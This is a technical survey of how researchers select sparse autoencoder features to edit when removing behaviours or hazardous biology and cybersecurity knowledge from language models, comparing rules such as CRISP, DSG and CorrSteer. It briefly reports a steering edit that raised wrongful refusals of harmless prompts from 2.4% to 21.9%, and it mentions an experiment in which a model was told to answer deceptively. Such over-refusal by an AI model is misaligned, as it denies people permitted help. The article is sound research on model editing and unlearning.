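# Choosing which sparse features to edit when removing an unwanted behavior from a language model

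## Sparse features, edits to them, and the selection problem

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network that represents a language model's internal activity as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary. Each item, called a feature, tends to be active on some recognizable kind of text, such as mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge or bugs in computer code. Researchers first used SAEs to study models, and now also use them to change models by turning down features that seem to cause an unwanted behavior, such as giving out dangerous virology information or switching to the wrong language halfway through an answer. The dictionary has tens of thousands of features or more, and the edit should change only a few. Choosing those few is the selection problem, which researchers usually address with simple cut-offs on how often or how strongly each feature is active.

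### From activations to features and back

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it holds one vector of numbers per token, the activation vector $x$, often a few thousand entries long. An SAE for that layer encodes the vector and then decodes it again. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, the technical paper for a set of SAEs that Google released for its Gemma 3 models, write the two steps as

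$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The encoder multiplies $x$ by a learned matrix, adds a learned offset, and applies a function $\sigma$ that sets most of the results to zero. The result, $f(x)$, is a long list of non-negative numbers, one for each feature, giving that feature's activation on the token. Column $i$ of the decoder matrix is feature $i$'s direction $d_i$, so the decoder's output is an offset plus a weighted sum of these directions, $\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$. SAE designs differ mainly in $\sigma$. A ReLU zeroes negative values, a JumpReLU zeroes anything under a threshold learned for each feature, and TopK keeps only the $K$ largest activations. Training pushes $\hat{x}$ towards $x$ while limiting the number or total strength of active features.

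The difference $x - \hat{x}$ is the reconstruction error. McDougall and colleagues report its mean square as a fraction of the mean squared error from always predicting the mean activation vector. That fraction can be large. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's production models. With fewer than 300 features active on an average token, the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. If part of an unwanted behavior depends on what the reconstruction misses, no choice of features to edit will remove that part.

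Dictionaries are much larger than the vectors they describe. The Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries have about 16,000 to a million features. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a similar release by the Qwen team, offers 32,000 to 128,000 for models whose vectors have 2,048 to 5,120 entries. Templeton and colleagues used up to 34 million. Researchers make dictionaries this large because of the superposition hypothesis, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them almost perpendicular directions.

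Rare concepts require even larger dictionaries. Templeton and colleagues found that a concept was likely to get its own feature only if its frequency in the data exceeded roughly one over the number of live features. By that rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with around a billion live features. Even their largest SAE had features for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although the model could list them all, and 65% of that SAE's features were dead, meaning inactive over a sample of ten million tokens. A small dictionary may therefore have no feature specific to a rare piece of hazardous knowledge that a researcher wants to remove.

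### Ablation, clamping and steering

Ablation takes a feature's contribution out. Since feature $i$ contributes $f_i(x)\,d_i$ to the reconstruction, the editor subtracts exactly that. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, do so for a chosen set of features $S$:

$$\tilde{x} = x - \sum_{i \in S} f_i(x)\,d_i.$$

The model then continues its forward pass from $\tilde{x}$. Because the subtraction starts from $x$ rather than $\hat{x}$, it preserves the reconstruction error. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025) describes a cruder variant that replaces the original vector with the edited reconstruction. This alters the model on every token, even where none of the chosen features is active. Mean-ablation sets a feature's activation to a reference average $r_i$ instead of zero. In the notation above, *What Do Sparse Autoencoder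 Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) defines it as adding $(r_i - f_i(x))\,d_i$.

Clamping forces the activation to any fixed value $c$, which amounts to

$$\tilde{x} = x + (c - f_i(x))\,d_i.$$

With $c = 0$ this is plain ablation. $c$ can also be negative, although the encoder never produces negative activations. Templeton and colleagues set the feature's value at every token position, mostly to between −10 and 10 times its highest observed activation. At around 100 times that activation, the model typically broke down and might repeat one token forever.

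Steering adds a multiple of the direction, $\tilde{x} = x + \alpha\,d_i$, regardless of the current activation. A negative $\alpha$ suppresses the feature. In the Qwen team's example, the model had started mixing Chinese into its answer to an English prompt. The team found a highly active Chinese-language feature and suppressed it, and the mixing stopped.

Zero-ablation does nothing on tokens where the feature is inactive, but steering, or clamping the feature to a negative value at every token, pushes the model along $d_i$ even on unrelated text. If a badly chosen feature rarely fires, ablating it may therefore do little harm, while a strong negative clamp may do much more.

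### The prompt-by-feature table

Nearly every method for choosing features starts with a table that has one row per prompt, one column per feature, and a label on each row for whether the behavior occurred. The rows with the behavior form the target set, and the rest form the control set. The table has far more columns than rows. In its toxic-language experiment, *Qwen-Scope* used 4,000 labelled texts per language to search dictionaries of about 32,000 and 64,000 features, and repeated the search at each layer.

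The choice of label matters as much as the columns. The *Qwen-Scope* data labels each text as toxic or clean. *CRISP* (Ashuach, Arad and colleagues, 2025), an SAE-based method for removing knowledge from a model, compares research abstracts on expert-level virology with abstracts on general biology. Both labels describe the input text rather than anything the model did. Labeling the behavior itself requires running the model and either grading its output or using the output directly, as Guo and colleagues do with the log-probability that the model assigns to the answer.

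For each feature, the SAE gives one activation per token, but the table has one cell per prompt. Pooling combines these activations into one number, and this step already favors some features over others. Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens. Feature A fires once, in the middle, at strength 8, while feature B fires on every token at strength 0.5.

| Pooling rule | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
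| Any activation (1 if it fires anywhere) | 1 | 1 |
| Maximum | 8 | 0.5 |
| Mean | 0.08 | 0.5 |
| Last token only | 0 | 0.5 |

A is sixteen times as strong as B under the maximum, but B is about six times as strong as A under the mean. *Qwen-Scope* uses the any-activation rule, so the average of a column is the feature's prevalence, the share of prompts on which it is active. But this rule is sensitive to prompt length. A feature that fires at random on 1% of tokens will be active on about 10% of ten-token prompts and 87% of 200-token prompts.

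No single pooling rule is best in general. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, listed the top features of whole assistant replies and judged by inspection that summing over tokens brought out high-level traits of a reply far more reliably than taking the maximum. They note that many features detect particular words or bits of syntax and fire on only a few tokens, and taking the maximum favors those features. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) compared pooling rules on raw activations, without an SAE, for texts about companies' environmental, social and governance records. The last token worked best for the environmental task, and the maximum worked best for the other two.

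There is a clearer case for encoding tokens before averaging them. *SLAM* (2026) uses this order because SAEs are trained on single-token vectors, and averaged vectors are unlike their training data. Consistent with this, Der and colleagues measured a normalized error for an ordinary SAE of 0.162 on single-token vectors and 0.355 on vectors averaged over a conversation turn.

### Responding, predicting and changing

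In a model that abandons correct answers when a user objects, some features will respond to the topic, becoming active whenever the conversation contains a disagreement, whether or not the model gives in. Others may be active mostly when the model gives in, perhaps because they track how confident the user sounds, and so they predict the behavior. An editor needs a feature whose suppression makes the model give in less often. A single feature can have all three properties, but the prompt-by-feature table gives direct evidence only about the first two.

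The most active features are not always the ones that most affect the output. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet a sentence to complete with the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. They ablated each active feature in turn and measured the effect on the answer, Sacramento. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest effect. The feature for California, an obvious step in the reasoning, ranked 97th by activation. The researchers call the example somewhat cherry-picked.

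In a broader test, Tiwari and colleagues told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer true-or-false questions deceptively and started from a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts truth from the activations. Ablating features that aligned with the probe, but to which the model's answer was not especially sensitive, flipped 6% of answers. Ablating the same number of features that also ranked high on sensitivity flipped 13% to 27%, depending on how many were ablated, and ablating random features flipped 1%. Guo and colleagues prove that, in general, association in such data does not determine the effect of an edit.

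An edit can change a model's output without removing the unwanted behavior. In one run by Tiwari and colleagues, on 800 statements, ablation turned 86 answers from "true" to "false" and only 4 the other way. The model said "false" more often but became no more accurate or honest. An edit can also strengthen the answer it is meant to suppress. In a case from Guo and colleagues, ablating one feature raised the probability that Gemma-2-9B names Turkish as the language of Turkey from 0.349 to 0.403, which would backfire on anyone trying to suppress that answer. The direction of the change therefore matters as well as its size.

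### Splitting and absorption

Choosing features is harder because one concept is often spread across several narrower features. This is called feature splitting, and it increases with the size of the dictionary. Templeton and colleagues found one San Francisco feature in their SAE with a million features, two in the SAE with four million, and eleven in the largest. There, a behavior tied to the broad concept would be divided among eleven columns of the table, each active on fewer prompts and a weaker candidate by itself.

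Splitting also undermines the most natural check, which is to ablate one feature and see whether the behavior goes away. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the features behind a chatbot's personas, reports a preliminary test in which ablating a single feature rarely changed a behavior already known to be tied to it. The researchers attribute this partly to splitting and partly to the model holding the same information at several tokens, each with its own features, so that it can rebuild at one position what the edit removed at another. They prefer to steer upwards along the feature's direction, which makes the associated behavior appear plainly. This shows that a feature can cause the behavior, but removing the behavior may still require editing the whole group of split features.

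Editing several features together can have large effects. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) studied tasks that a model must learn from examples in its prompt. On one task, ablating nine selected features together cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while ablating random sets of nine features with similar frequency and strength left it at 93.6% on average. Drops ranged from 4.3 to 82.1 percentage points across tasks and types of SAE.

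Absorption, a less visible fault, occurs when a specific feature takes over cases that ought to belong to a general one. For example, a city feature might be active on Lyon, Osaka and Quito but inactive on Paris, because the direction of a separate Paris feature already includes the "city" component. The training penalty on active features encourages this, since one active feature is penalized less than two. The city column in the table then has zeros for prompts that are plainly about a city. Ablating the city feature leaves Paris untouched, and the feature's most active examples would not reveal the omission.

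Matryoshka training, one attempted remedy, trains nested dictionaries of increasing width inside a single SAE. According to *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), the smaller widths tend to hold coarse, widely used features and the larger ones more specific concepts. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* cites evidence that this training reduces absorption. McDougall and colleagues still list splitting among the open problems, along with whether Matryoshka SAEs resolve it.

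### Two ways to choose wrongly

A selection can include a harmless feature or miss a responsible one. Editing a harmless feature damages something the model should have kept. Ashuach and colleagues give the example of a model that loses its knowledge of how to make a virus more transmissible and also loses the ability to explain how the immune system responds to viral infections. Their method fine-tunes a model to suppress selected features on the virology texts. On Llama-3.1-8B, it lowered accuracy on ordinary biology questions from 76.8% to 74.1%. Two other methods, which alter the model's whole internal representation, lowered it to 67.8% and 62.2% and removed less of the hazardous knowledge. The methods differ in more than precision, so the comparison only suggests how much damage careless selection does.

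Missing a responsible feature leaves some or all of the behavior in place. If the missed features are enough to sustain the behavior, ablating the other responsible features has no visible effect, so they appear uninvolved. Whether missing features is worse than editing too many depends on the purpose of the edit. Someone removing weapons knowledge will accept some damage to the model's knowledge of related biology, but someone correcting an irritating habit of style probably should not.

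A looser cut-off misses fewer features that contribute to the unwanted behavior, but it also selects more harmless ones. Statisticians usually set such cut-offs with p-values. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference between target and control prompts at least as large as the one observed if the feature responded the same way to both. A small p-value is evidence that the feature responds differently, but it doesn't measure the size of the difference or the chance that editing the feature would change the model's behavior.

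## Count, ratio and percentile rules now used to pick features

Researchers who remove knowledge with SAEs mostly discard features that fail a cut-off and edit the top few that remain, without computing p-values. Several of the rules now in use adapt one from 2024.

### The 1% rule

In *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried to remove hazardous biology knowledge from two small Google models, Gemma-2B-it and Gemma-2-2B-it. Their target set (the "forget set" in unlearning papers) was the biology text that accompanies WMDP (the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about knowledge useful for building weapons. Their control set (the "retain set") was WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

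For each feature $i$ they computed the share of tokens on which it is active, $p_i^T$ in the target set and $p_i^C$ in the control set. They discarded every feature whose control share exceeded a threshold, for example 0.01, sorted the rest by target share, and took the top $N$:

$$S = \text{top-}N \text{ by } p_i^T \text{ among } \{\, i : p_i^C \le 0.01 \,\}.$$

This rule never compares the two shares with each other. It ranks a feature active on 0.9% of control tokens and 1.1% of target tokens above one active on 0% of control tokens and 1.0% of target tokens, although the second is far more specific to the target. The rule also treats both shares as exact, no matter how many tokens they were calculated from.

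To measure forgetting, the researchers used only questions that the unedited model answered correctly under all 24 orderings of the four options, which excludes most lucky guesses. Gemma-2B-it did so on 172 of 1,273 questions. They began with one feature, which fires on text about natural selection, mutation and adaptation, and one question about antibiotic resistance in bats. Setting the feature to zero left the probability of the correct answer above 0.99. The probability began to fall when they clamped the feature to between −10 and −15, and at around −20 the model was just as confident in a wrong answer. They applied the clamp only on tokens where the feature was already active. They concluded that zero-ablation is ineffective and that negative clamping is necessary.

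Evolution is part of ordinary biology, so this edit may well remove more than hazardous knowledge. Farrell and colleagues found no drop in performance on unrelated exam questions with clamps as low as −30. But those questions covered US history, geography, computer science and human aging, so they didn't test whether the model had forgotten how natural selection works.

Farrell and colleagues used the rule to edit several features at once in an SAE with about 16,000 features at layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B-it. Editing 10 features raised the model's prediction error on ordinary web text less than editing 20 or 50 did, but the number of features made no clear difference to the exam scores. They compared these edits with RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), which fine-tunes the model to move its activations on target texts in a random direction while keeping its activations on control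 texts unchanged. At similar levels of forgetting, the SAE edits did more damage than RMU on the unrelated exam questions and less on web text. They concluded that the side effects of the SAE edits were similar to or larger than RMU's.

In one control experiment, they kept the selected features as triggers but clamped a randomly chosen feature instead whenever one fired. Forgetting dropped substantially on Gemma-2-2B-it but not at all on Gemma-2B-it. In Gemma-2B-it, the selected features seem to have detected biology text, and pushing the activations hard in almost any direction was enough to spoil the answer. A large drop in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the rule found the features that hold the knowledge. *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports a related problem in image generators, where multiplying features by negative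 numbers pushed activations outside their normal range and left visible artifacts in the images.

### A stricter cut-off on a closer control set

Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, kept the procedure but gave 0.0001 as an example cut-off, a hundred times stricter. They also replaced WikiText with WMDP's control corpus of harmless biology. The meaning of a cut-off on the control share depends on the control set, so the two numbers are not comparable. A feature for laboratory vocabulary, for example, could easily be rare in Wikipedia and common in biology papers.

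A stricter cut-off is also noisier. In a control sample of 100,000 tokens, a cut-off of 0.0001 allows a feature to be active on at most 10 tokens. A feature whose true frequency is 1.5 times the cut-off would be active on 15 tokens on average, but about 12% of the time it would be active on 10 or fewer by chance and pass the filter. The real error is larger because this calculation assumes that tokens are independent, while one article on a topic can activate a feature dozens of times.

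The researchers tried two edits on Gemma-2-2B. "Clamp Prime" clamps the selected features only when their activation exceeds a small threshold. When any selected feature fires, "Refusal Clamp" instead clamps one other feature, which an automatic labeller had associated with refusal.

| | WMDP biology accuracy | General knowledge accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 58.6% | 57.1% |
| RMU | 31.5% | 58.3% |
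| Clamp Prime, 5 features | 29.9% | 55.2% |
| Refusal Clamp, 10 features | 27.2% | 53.5% |

Random guessing would score 25%. Both clamps removed more of the targeted knowledge than RMU did, but also more general knowledge. Khoriaty and colleagues point out that the comparison somewhat favors their method, because they trained RMU with WikiText as its control set, so the training included no harmless biology to preserve.

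### Counts and ratios in CRISP

CRISP, the fine-tuning method from Ashuach and colleagues that the previous section mentioned, does compare the two sets. It starts with raw counts. If $n_i^T$ and $n_i^C$ are the numbers of target and control tokens on which feature $i$ is active, and $A_i^T$ and $A_i^C$ are the sums of its activations over those tokens, the two scores are

$$\Delta_i = n_i^T - n_i^C, \qquad \rho_i = \frac{A_i^T}{A_i^C + \epsilon},$$

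where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The method takes the $k$ features with the largest $\Delta_i$ in each layer and keeps those with $\rho_i \ge 3$.

Requiring a large count difference before applying the ratio removes features that fire only a handful of times in the target set and never in the control set. With a ratio alone, these features would rank highly, many of them by luck.

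But raw counts depend on the size of each corpus. If the target set has 1.2 million tokens and the control set has 1 million, a feature active on 1% of tokens in both has a count difference of 2,000, even though it does not distinguish the sets. A feature active on 0.1% of target tokens and no control tokens has a difference of 1,200, so it ranks lower. The ratio filter removes the useless feature, whose ratio is only 1.2, but only after it has filled one of the $k$ places. The ratio also depends on corpus size. Doubling the target set doubles every $\rho_i$, so a cut-off of 3 then admits features that previously had a ratio of 1.5. Ashuach and colleagues largely avoided the problem in their biology experiment by sampling 5,000 documents for each set and truncating each document to 1,000 characters. Anyone who applies the formulas to corpora of unequal size should first divide each count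 by the number of tokens in its corpus.

Equal corpora don't remove the dependence on topics. The top ten target features that the method found at layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B include one for the shingles virus and one for yellow fever. These features rank highly partly because the target corpus contains many papers on those diseases. A different mix of virology papers would change the list, although the hazardous knowledge to be removed would be the same.

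In Gemma-2-2B, the method selected some features whose labels seem unrelated to virology. Neuronpedia, a website of automatically written feature descriptions, labels one as being about flowers and another as being about financial crises. Ashuach and colleagues found that the first also fires on text about viral replication and the second on text about poisoning and terrorism. They suggest that the SAE has entangled several concepts in one feature, or that the labels are too narrow. The same top ten includes a feature labelled as economic inequality, which they do not discuss. The ranking does not show whether such a feature is part of the model's virology knowledge or an accident of the corpus.

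On Llama-3.1-8B, CRISP cut accuracy on hazardous biology from 68.3% to 30.9%, compared with 34.5% for RMU and 41.4% for ELM, another fine-tuning method. On Gemma-2-2B, CRISP left hazardous biology accuracy slightly higher than the other two did (29.7% against 27.8% for both), but it lowered accuracy on ordinary biology by less than one point, while RMU lowered it by 6.5 points and ELM by nearly 15. CRISP also fine-tunes the weights with separate terms that protect ordinary text and fluency, so we can't tell from these figures how much the selection rule contributed.

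### Squared activations and percentile cuts

Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, replaced counts with squared activations in a method called Dynamic SAE Guardrails (DSG). Each feature gets a score on each set, its mean squared activation, and the ratio of the two decides which features are candidates:

$$r_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}_T[f_i^2]}{\max(\mathbb{E}_C[f_i^2],\, \epsilon)}.$$

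Features whose ratio falls in the top 5% of the dictionary go forward, and the method edits the 10 to 30 of them with the highest target score. Squaring gives strong activations far more weight, so one token at strength 10 counts as much as a hundred at strength 1. (Whether frequency or strength is the better criterion is a matter for a later section.)

Averages remove the dependence on corpus size that CRISP's sums have. But a percentile cut always passes the same number of features, so it cannot show that the target and control sets do not differ. In a dictionary of 16,000 features, the top 5% is about 800. If someone split a single corpus at random into a "target" half and a "control" half, the rule would still produce about 800 candidates and pick 20 of them to edit.

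Muhamed and colleagues justify the squared activation with an argument from Fisher information, a statistical measure of how precisely data determine a parameter. Suppose that the SAE's reconstruction of a $d$-dimensional activation vector has Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction. The gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to feature $i$'s direction is the feature's activation times the residual, divided by $\sigma^2$. Squaring this and averaging gives a total Fisher information of

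$$\frac{d}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}[f_i^2].$$

That result concerns the SAE's parameters and not the language model's behavior, so a second theorem makes the connection. It assumes that changing feature $i$ from 0 to $a$ shifts the model's output by $a\,u_i$, where the vector $u_i$ is the same in every context, and that the output also has Gaussian noise. The divergence between two Gaussians with equal variance is the squared distance between their means over twice the variance, so the expected effect of zeroing the feature is

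$$\text{Influence}(i) = \frac{\lVert u_i \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}[f_i^2].$$

The unknown sensitivity $\lVert u_i \rVert^2$ cancels in the ratio $r_i$ because the numerator and denominator are for the same feature. Under the assumptions, $r_i$ is exactly the feature's importance on target text divided by its importance on control text.

The argument does not cover the rest of the method. After the percentile cut, DSG ranks different features by their target score alone, where the sensitivities do not cancel. Muhamed and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that these sensitivities can differ, so activation strength "alone need not rank different features by causal influence". The theorem also concerns zero-ablation, which Farrell and colleagues found had no effect in their test case, whereas DSG clamps features to values as low as −500. The appendix notes that for a clamp at $-c$,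 the squared activation is replaced by $(f_i + c)^2$, the squared change in activation. With $c = 500$, this is only 19% larger for a feature active at 50 than for one active at 5, although the squared activation is a hundred times larger. At such clamps the activation hardly affects the size of the edit, and most of the difference between features must come from the sensitivities that the score leaves out.

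On the 522 biology questions that Gemma-2-2B-it originally answered correctly in every ordering, DSG reduced accuracy from 100% to 29.6%, compared with 50.0% for RMU and 59.2% for the 1% rule. Accuracy on general questions stayed above 99% for all three. Much of DSG's success comes from a gate that computes the share of tokens in a text on which any selected feature fires, and clamps only if that share exceeds the 95th percentile among control texts. With the gate off, so that only the selection rules differed, choosing features by squared activation gave about 8% lower accuracy on hazardous biology than choosing them by frequency.

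They also tried choosing features without activation statistics. They searched Neuronpedia's descriptions for "Biology" or "Cybersecurity", took the 20 most relevant features, and tried various thresholds for the gate. At the best thresholds, this still beat RMU and the 1% rule. So with a good gate, the exact choice of features may matter less than one would expect from the elaborate scoring methods, at least for a broad subject that many features represent.

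Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections*, use DSG's ratio and percentile cut to guide fine-tuning rather than clamping. From the candidates that pass, they take the $K$ features with the highest target scores. They also take the $K$ features with the lowest target scores in the whole dictionary. The first group's directions span a subspace relevant to the target, and the second group's span an irrelevant one. Fine-tuning pushes the model's activations on target text into the irrelevant subspace and penalizes weight changes outside the relevant one. The method used 1,024 features, far more than any of the clamping methods. On WMDP's cybersecurity questions, it improved forgetting by 3.22% over RMU.

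If more than $K$ features never fire on the target set, they all tie at zero at the bottom of the ranking, and the choice among them is arbitrary. This probably does little harm here, because the method needs only some directions unrelated to the target. But the only evidence that these features are "irrelevant" is that they never fired on one corpus.

### Correlation with the model's success

The rules so far label texts by subject. CorrSteer, which Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2025), in *CorrSteer*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, labels what the model does. The model answers each prompt, a grader scores the answer $y$, and the method computes the Pearson correlation between that score and each feature's activation $z_i$ on the generated tokens:

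$$r_i = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(z_i, y)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(z_i)\operatorname{Var}(y)}}.$$

For answers longer than one token, $z_i$ is the maximum over the generated tokens. The main variant picks the feature with the highest positive correlation in each layer and strengthens it during generation by its average activation on successful answers. A pruned variant keeps only the features that improve accuracy on validation prompts when each is steered alone. A correlation does not depend on the units of the activation or on the number of prompts, which fixes two of the problems above.

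On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests that a model should refuse, the main variant raised Gemma-2-2B's refusal rate from 46.6% to 73.8%. On MMLU, a general knowledge exam, it raised accuracy from 52.2% to 55.5%. Fine-tuning reached 55.8% on MMLU, but 41% of the answers it changed became wrong, against 21% for CorrSteer. Cho and colleagues also tested DSG's selection criterion in their own procedure, where the HarmBench refusal rate was 45.9%, no better than the unedited model's. DSG's criterion was designed for suppressing knowledge, and they used it to strengthen a behavior, so this result is little evidence of how well DSG works in its original role.

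Small samples make the results noisy. The researchers repeated the procedure with five random seeds, which for HarmBench meant five different samples of 108 prompts. The standard deviation of the final refusal rate was 8.8 points, and 20.2 points for the pruned variant. On MMLU, with 4,000 samples, it was 0.6 points for the main variant. The researchers conclude that 100 samples is the minimum and that stable performance requires 4,000.

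Searching many features makes chance correlations a bigger problem in small samples. If 16,000 independent features had no relation to the outcome, the largest correlation among them would still average about 0.37 with 108 prompts and about 0.06 with 4,000. These figures are rough because real features are neither independent nor normally distributed, but a correlation of 0.3 could be strong evidence of a relationship with 4,000 prompts and still be due to chance with 108. CorrSteer takes the top feature in each layer as long as its correlation is positive, a condition that some feature always meets in a small sample.

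Cho and colleagues tested for chance correlations on MMLU by shuffling the labels, and found that almost none survived in any layer. Steering with the features selected from shuffled labels reduced accuracy to 28.6%, close to the 25% expected from random guessing, even when the model could answer only A, B, C or D. This shows that the real labels carried information on MMLU, where the sample was large, but it doesn't establish the same for HarmBench.

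A high correlation can also come from an irrelevant part of the outcome, such as the answer's format. An exam answer counts as correct only if it is a valid letter, and Gemma-2-2B often produced something else. In one run, forcing the unedited model to choose one of the four letters raised accuracy from 52.2% to 55.4%, most of the way to CorrSteer's 56.3%. However, CorrSteer kept 89% of its gain after every feature related to punctuation, code or formatting was removed.

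Subtracting features correlated with failure gave the least encouraging results for removing a behavior. Subtracting the single most correlated feature had essentially no effect, while subtracting one per layer cut accuracy on a test of social bias from 75.4% to 12.2% and on a harder version of MMLU from 14.0% to 0.7%. Cho and colleagues infer that steering should strengthen features associated with success and not subtract those associated with failure. The drop in accuracy may be partly due to the editing method, since steering also acts on tokens where the feature is inactive, whereas the 1% rule's clamp does not.

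### Two rules from autumn 2026

Newer methods mostly refine the scores and keep the same cut-offs. In *Neuralyzing the Trace*, Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji (2026) aim to remove what a model knows about a single person, a much narrower target than virology. They argue that ordinary SAEs are bad at this because training rewards a feature for how much variation it explains, and one person's biography explains very little. In one layer of a Qwen model, the three main directions of background text had about 329 times as much energy as the three main directions that remained in the target text after that background was removed.

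Their method, SCALPEL, trains a new SAE with an additional contrastive objective, which pulls together different phrasings of the same facts and pushes them away from control text. It then scores each feature by

$$s_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}_T[f_i]\,\lVert d_i \rVert}{\mathbb{E}_C[f_i]\,\lVert d_i \rVert + \epsilon},$$

and subtracts the contribution of every feature with $s_i$ above a minimum $s_{\min}$. Multiplying by the length of the direction $d_i$ measures what the feature actually adds to the model's activations. If each selected feature has $s_i \ge s_{\min}$, its average contribution on control text is at most $1/s_{\min}$ of its contribution on target text. Adding up over the selected features gives a limit on the average disturbance to control text, which none of the earlier cut-offs provides. The limit applies to the size of the change in activations and not to what the change does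 to the answers.

On a benchmark of invented authors, the five best features for each author had an average score of 1.9 in an ordinary SAE, 4.0 with the contrastive objective, and 24.5 in the full method. In the ordinary SAE, even the best features were on average less than twice as active on the target as on the background, so no cut-off could have produced a precise edit. The full method's unlearning was about as selective as RMU's. When Zehavi and colleagues then edited 50 features one at a time, those with higher scores generally gave better results, but with exceptions. If no feature reaches $s_{\min}$, the method uses the highest-scoring one anyway, so like the percentile rules it always selects at least one feature.

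Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models*, apply the same approach to robots. Their models sometimes close the gripper on empty air and then carry on as if they were holding the object. The researchers sort attempts into successes, failures with such a hallucination, and ordinary failures, and they average each feature's peak activation within each group. Their ranking combines several differences, which together reduce to

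$$2.5\,\bar m_{\text{hallucination}} - 1.5\,\bar m_{\text{success}} - \bar m_{\text{ordinary failure}}.$$

Including ordinary failures improves the score because it penalizes features that respond to failure in general. But the score uses raw activation, which favors features with large values, and peaks tend to be higher in longer recordings. If failed attempts run longer than successful ones, some features will look associated with hallucination for that reason alone. Fine-tuning the models to suppress the top-ranked features and strengthen those associated with success reduced hallucinations by an average of 21.7 percentage points and raised task success by 22.1 points. Lee and colleagues report that 89% of the behaviors that had worked before still worked afterwards.

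### Tuning the cut-off on the outcome

None of these rules tests whether a feature's difference could be due to chance, and there is a good argument that they don't need to. The purpose is to change the model's behavior, and a researcher can measure that directly. The researcher can try many cut-offs, make each edit, measure what knowledge the model loses and keeps, and choose the cut-off that works best on a validation set. Unlike a conventional p-value threshold such as 0.05, a cut-off chosen this way takes into account the harm of losing ordinary biology knowledge and of leaving hazardous biology knowledge in place.

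Ashuach and colleagues properly kept tuning separate from testing. They split both the WMDP questions and the ordinary biology questions into validation and test halves, and tried 200 configurations of each method. They chose the best by a combined score for forgetting, retention and general knowledge, and reported results on the test half, which would have shown whether the rule had selected mostly noise.

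Chance also matters less in a large corpus. A feature active on 1% of a million tokens fires 10,000 times, which gives a quite precise estimate of its frequency even allowing for clustering within documents. Muhamed and colleagues found that DSG's performance was steady with 20% to 80% of their data and declined noticeably only below 20%. For the most active features on a broad subject, a significance test would probably confirm the ranking.

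However, validation tests the set of features as a whole. If only 10 of 50 features contribute to removing the behavior, the set still passes as long as any damage from editing the other 40 does not show up in the scores. Farrell and colleagues' experiment with random directions is a stronger example, since in one of their two models a set of entirely different features scored just as well. CorrSteer's pruned variant tests features individually, but a feature that works only in combination with others will fail that test.

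The scores also cover only the kinds of damage that researchers chose to measure. Cho and colleagues varied the steering strength in one run on Gemma-2-2B. At their standard strength, refusal of harmful requests rose from 46.4% to 60.4% and general knowledge barely changed. A researcher who tuned on those two measures alone would have missed a rise in wrongful refusals from 2.4% to 21.9% on XSTest, a set of prompts that includes harmless requests that sound dangerous.

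Tuning is also subject to sampling error. Half of the WMDP biology set is about 636 questions, so an accuracy near 30% has a standard error of about 1.8 points. Among 200 configurations, many will differ by less than that, and part of the winner's lead will be due to chance. A separate test half gives an unbiased estimate of the winner's accuracy, but not every study holds one out. Muhamed and colleagues report, for each method, the configuration with the lowest WMDP accuracy among those that kept 99% of general knowledge, so the published figure is the lowest found in a search. Wang and colleagues chose which layer to edit by its effect on the same WMDP cybersecurity test questions they then used to compare methods.

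A tuned cut-off may not suit the next task either. These are the settings that won in the searches by Muhamed and colleagues, who also retuned the 1% rule, and by Ashuach and colleagues:

| Rule and model | Subject | Features selected | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% rule, Gemma-2-2B-it | Biology | 5 | 1% of control tokens |
| 1% rule, Gemma-2-2B-it | Cybersecurity | 10 | 0.5% of control tokens |
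| DSG, Gemma-2-2B-it | Biology | 20 | 95th percentile |
| DSG, Gemma-2-2B-it | Cybersecurity | 30 | 90th percentile |
| CRISP, Gemma-2-2B | Biology | Up to 30 in each of 6 layers | Ratio of 3 |
| CRISP, Gemma-2-2B | Cybersecurity | Up to 50 in each of 6 layers | Ratio of 3 |
| CRISP, Llama-3.1-8B | Biology | Up to 10 in each of 13 layers | Ratio of 3 |
| CRISP, Llama-3.1-8B | Cybersecurity | Up to 50 in each of 8 layers | Ratio of 3 |

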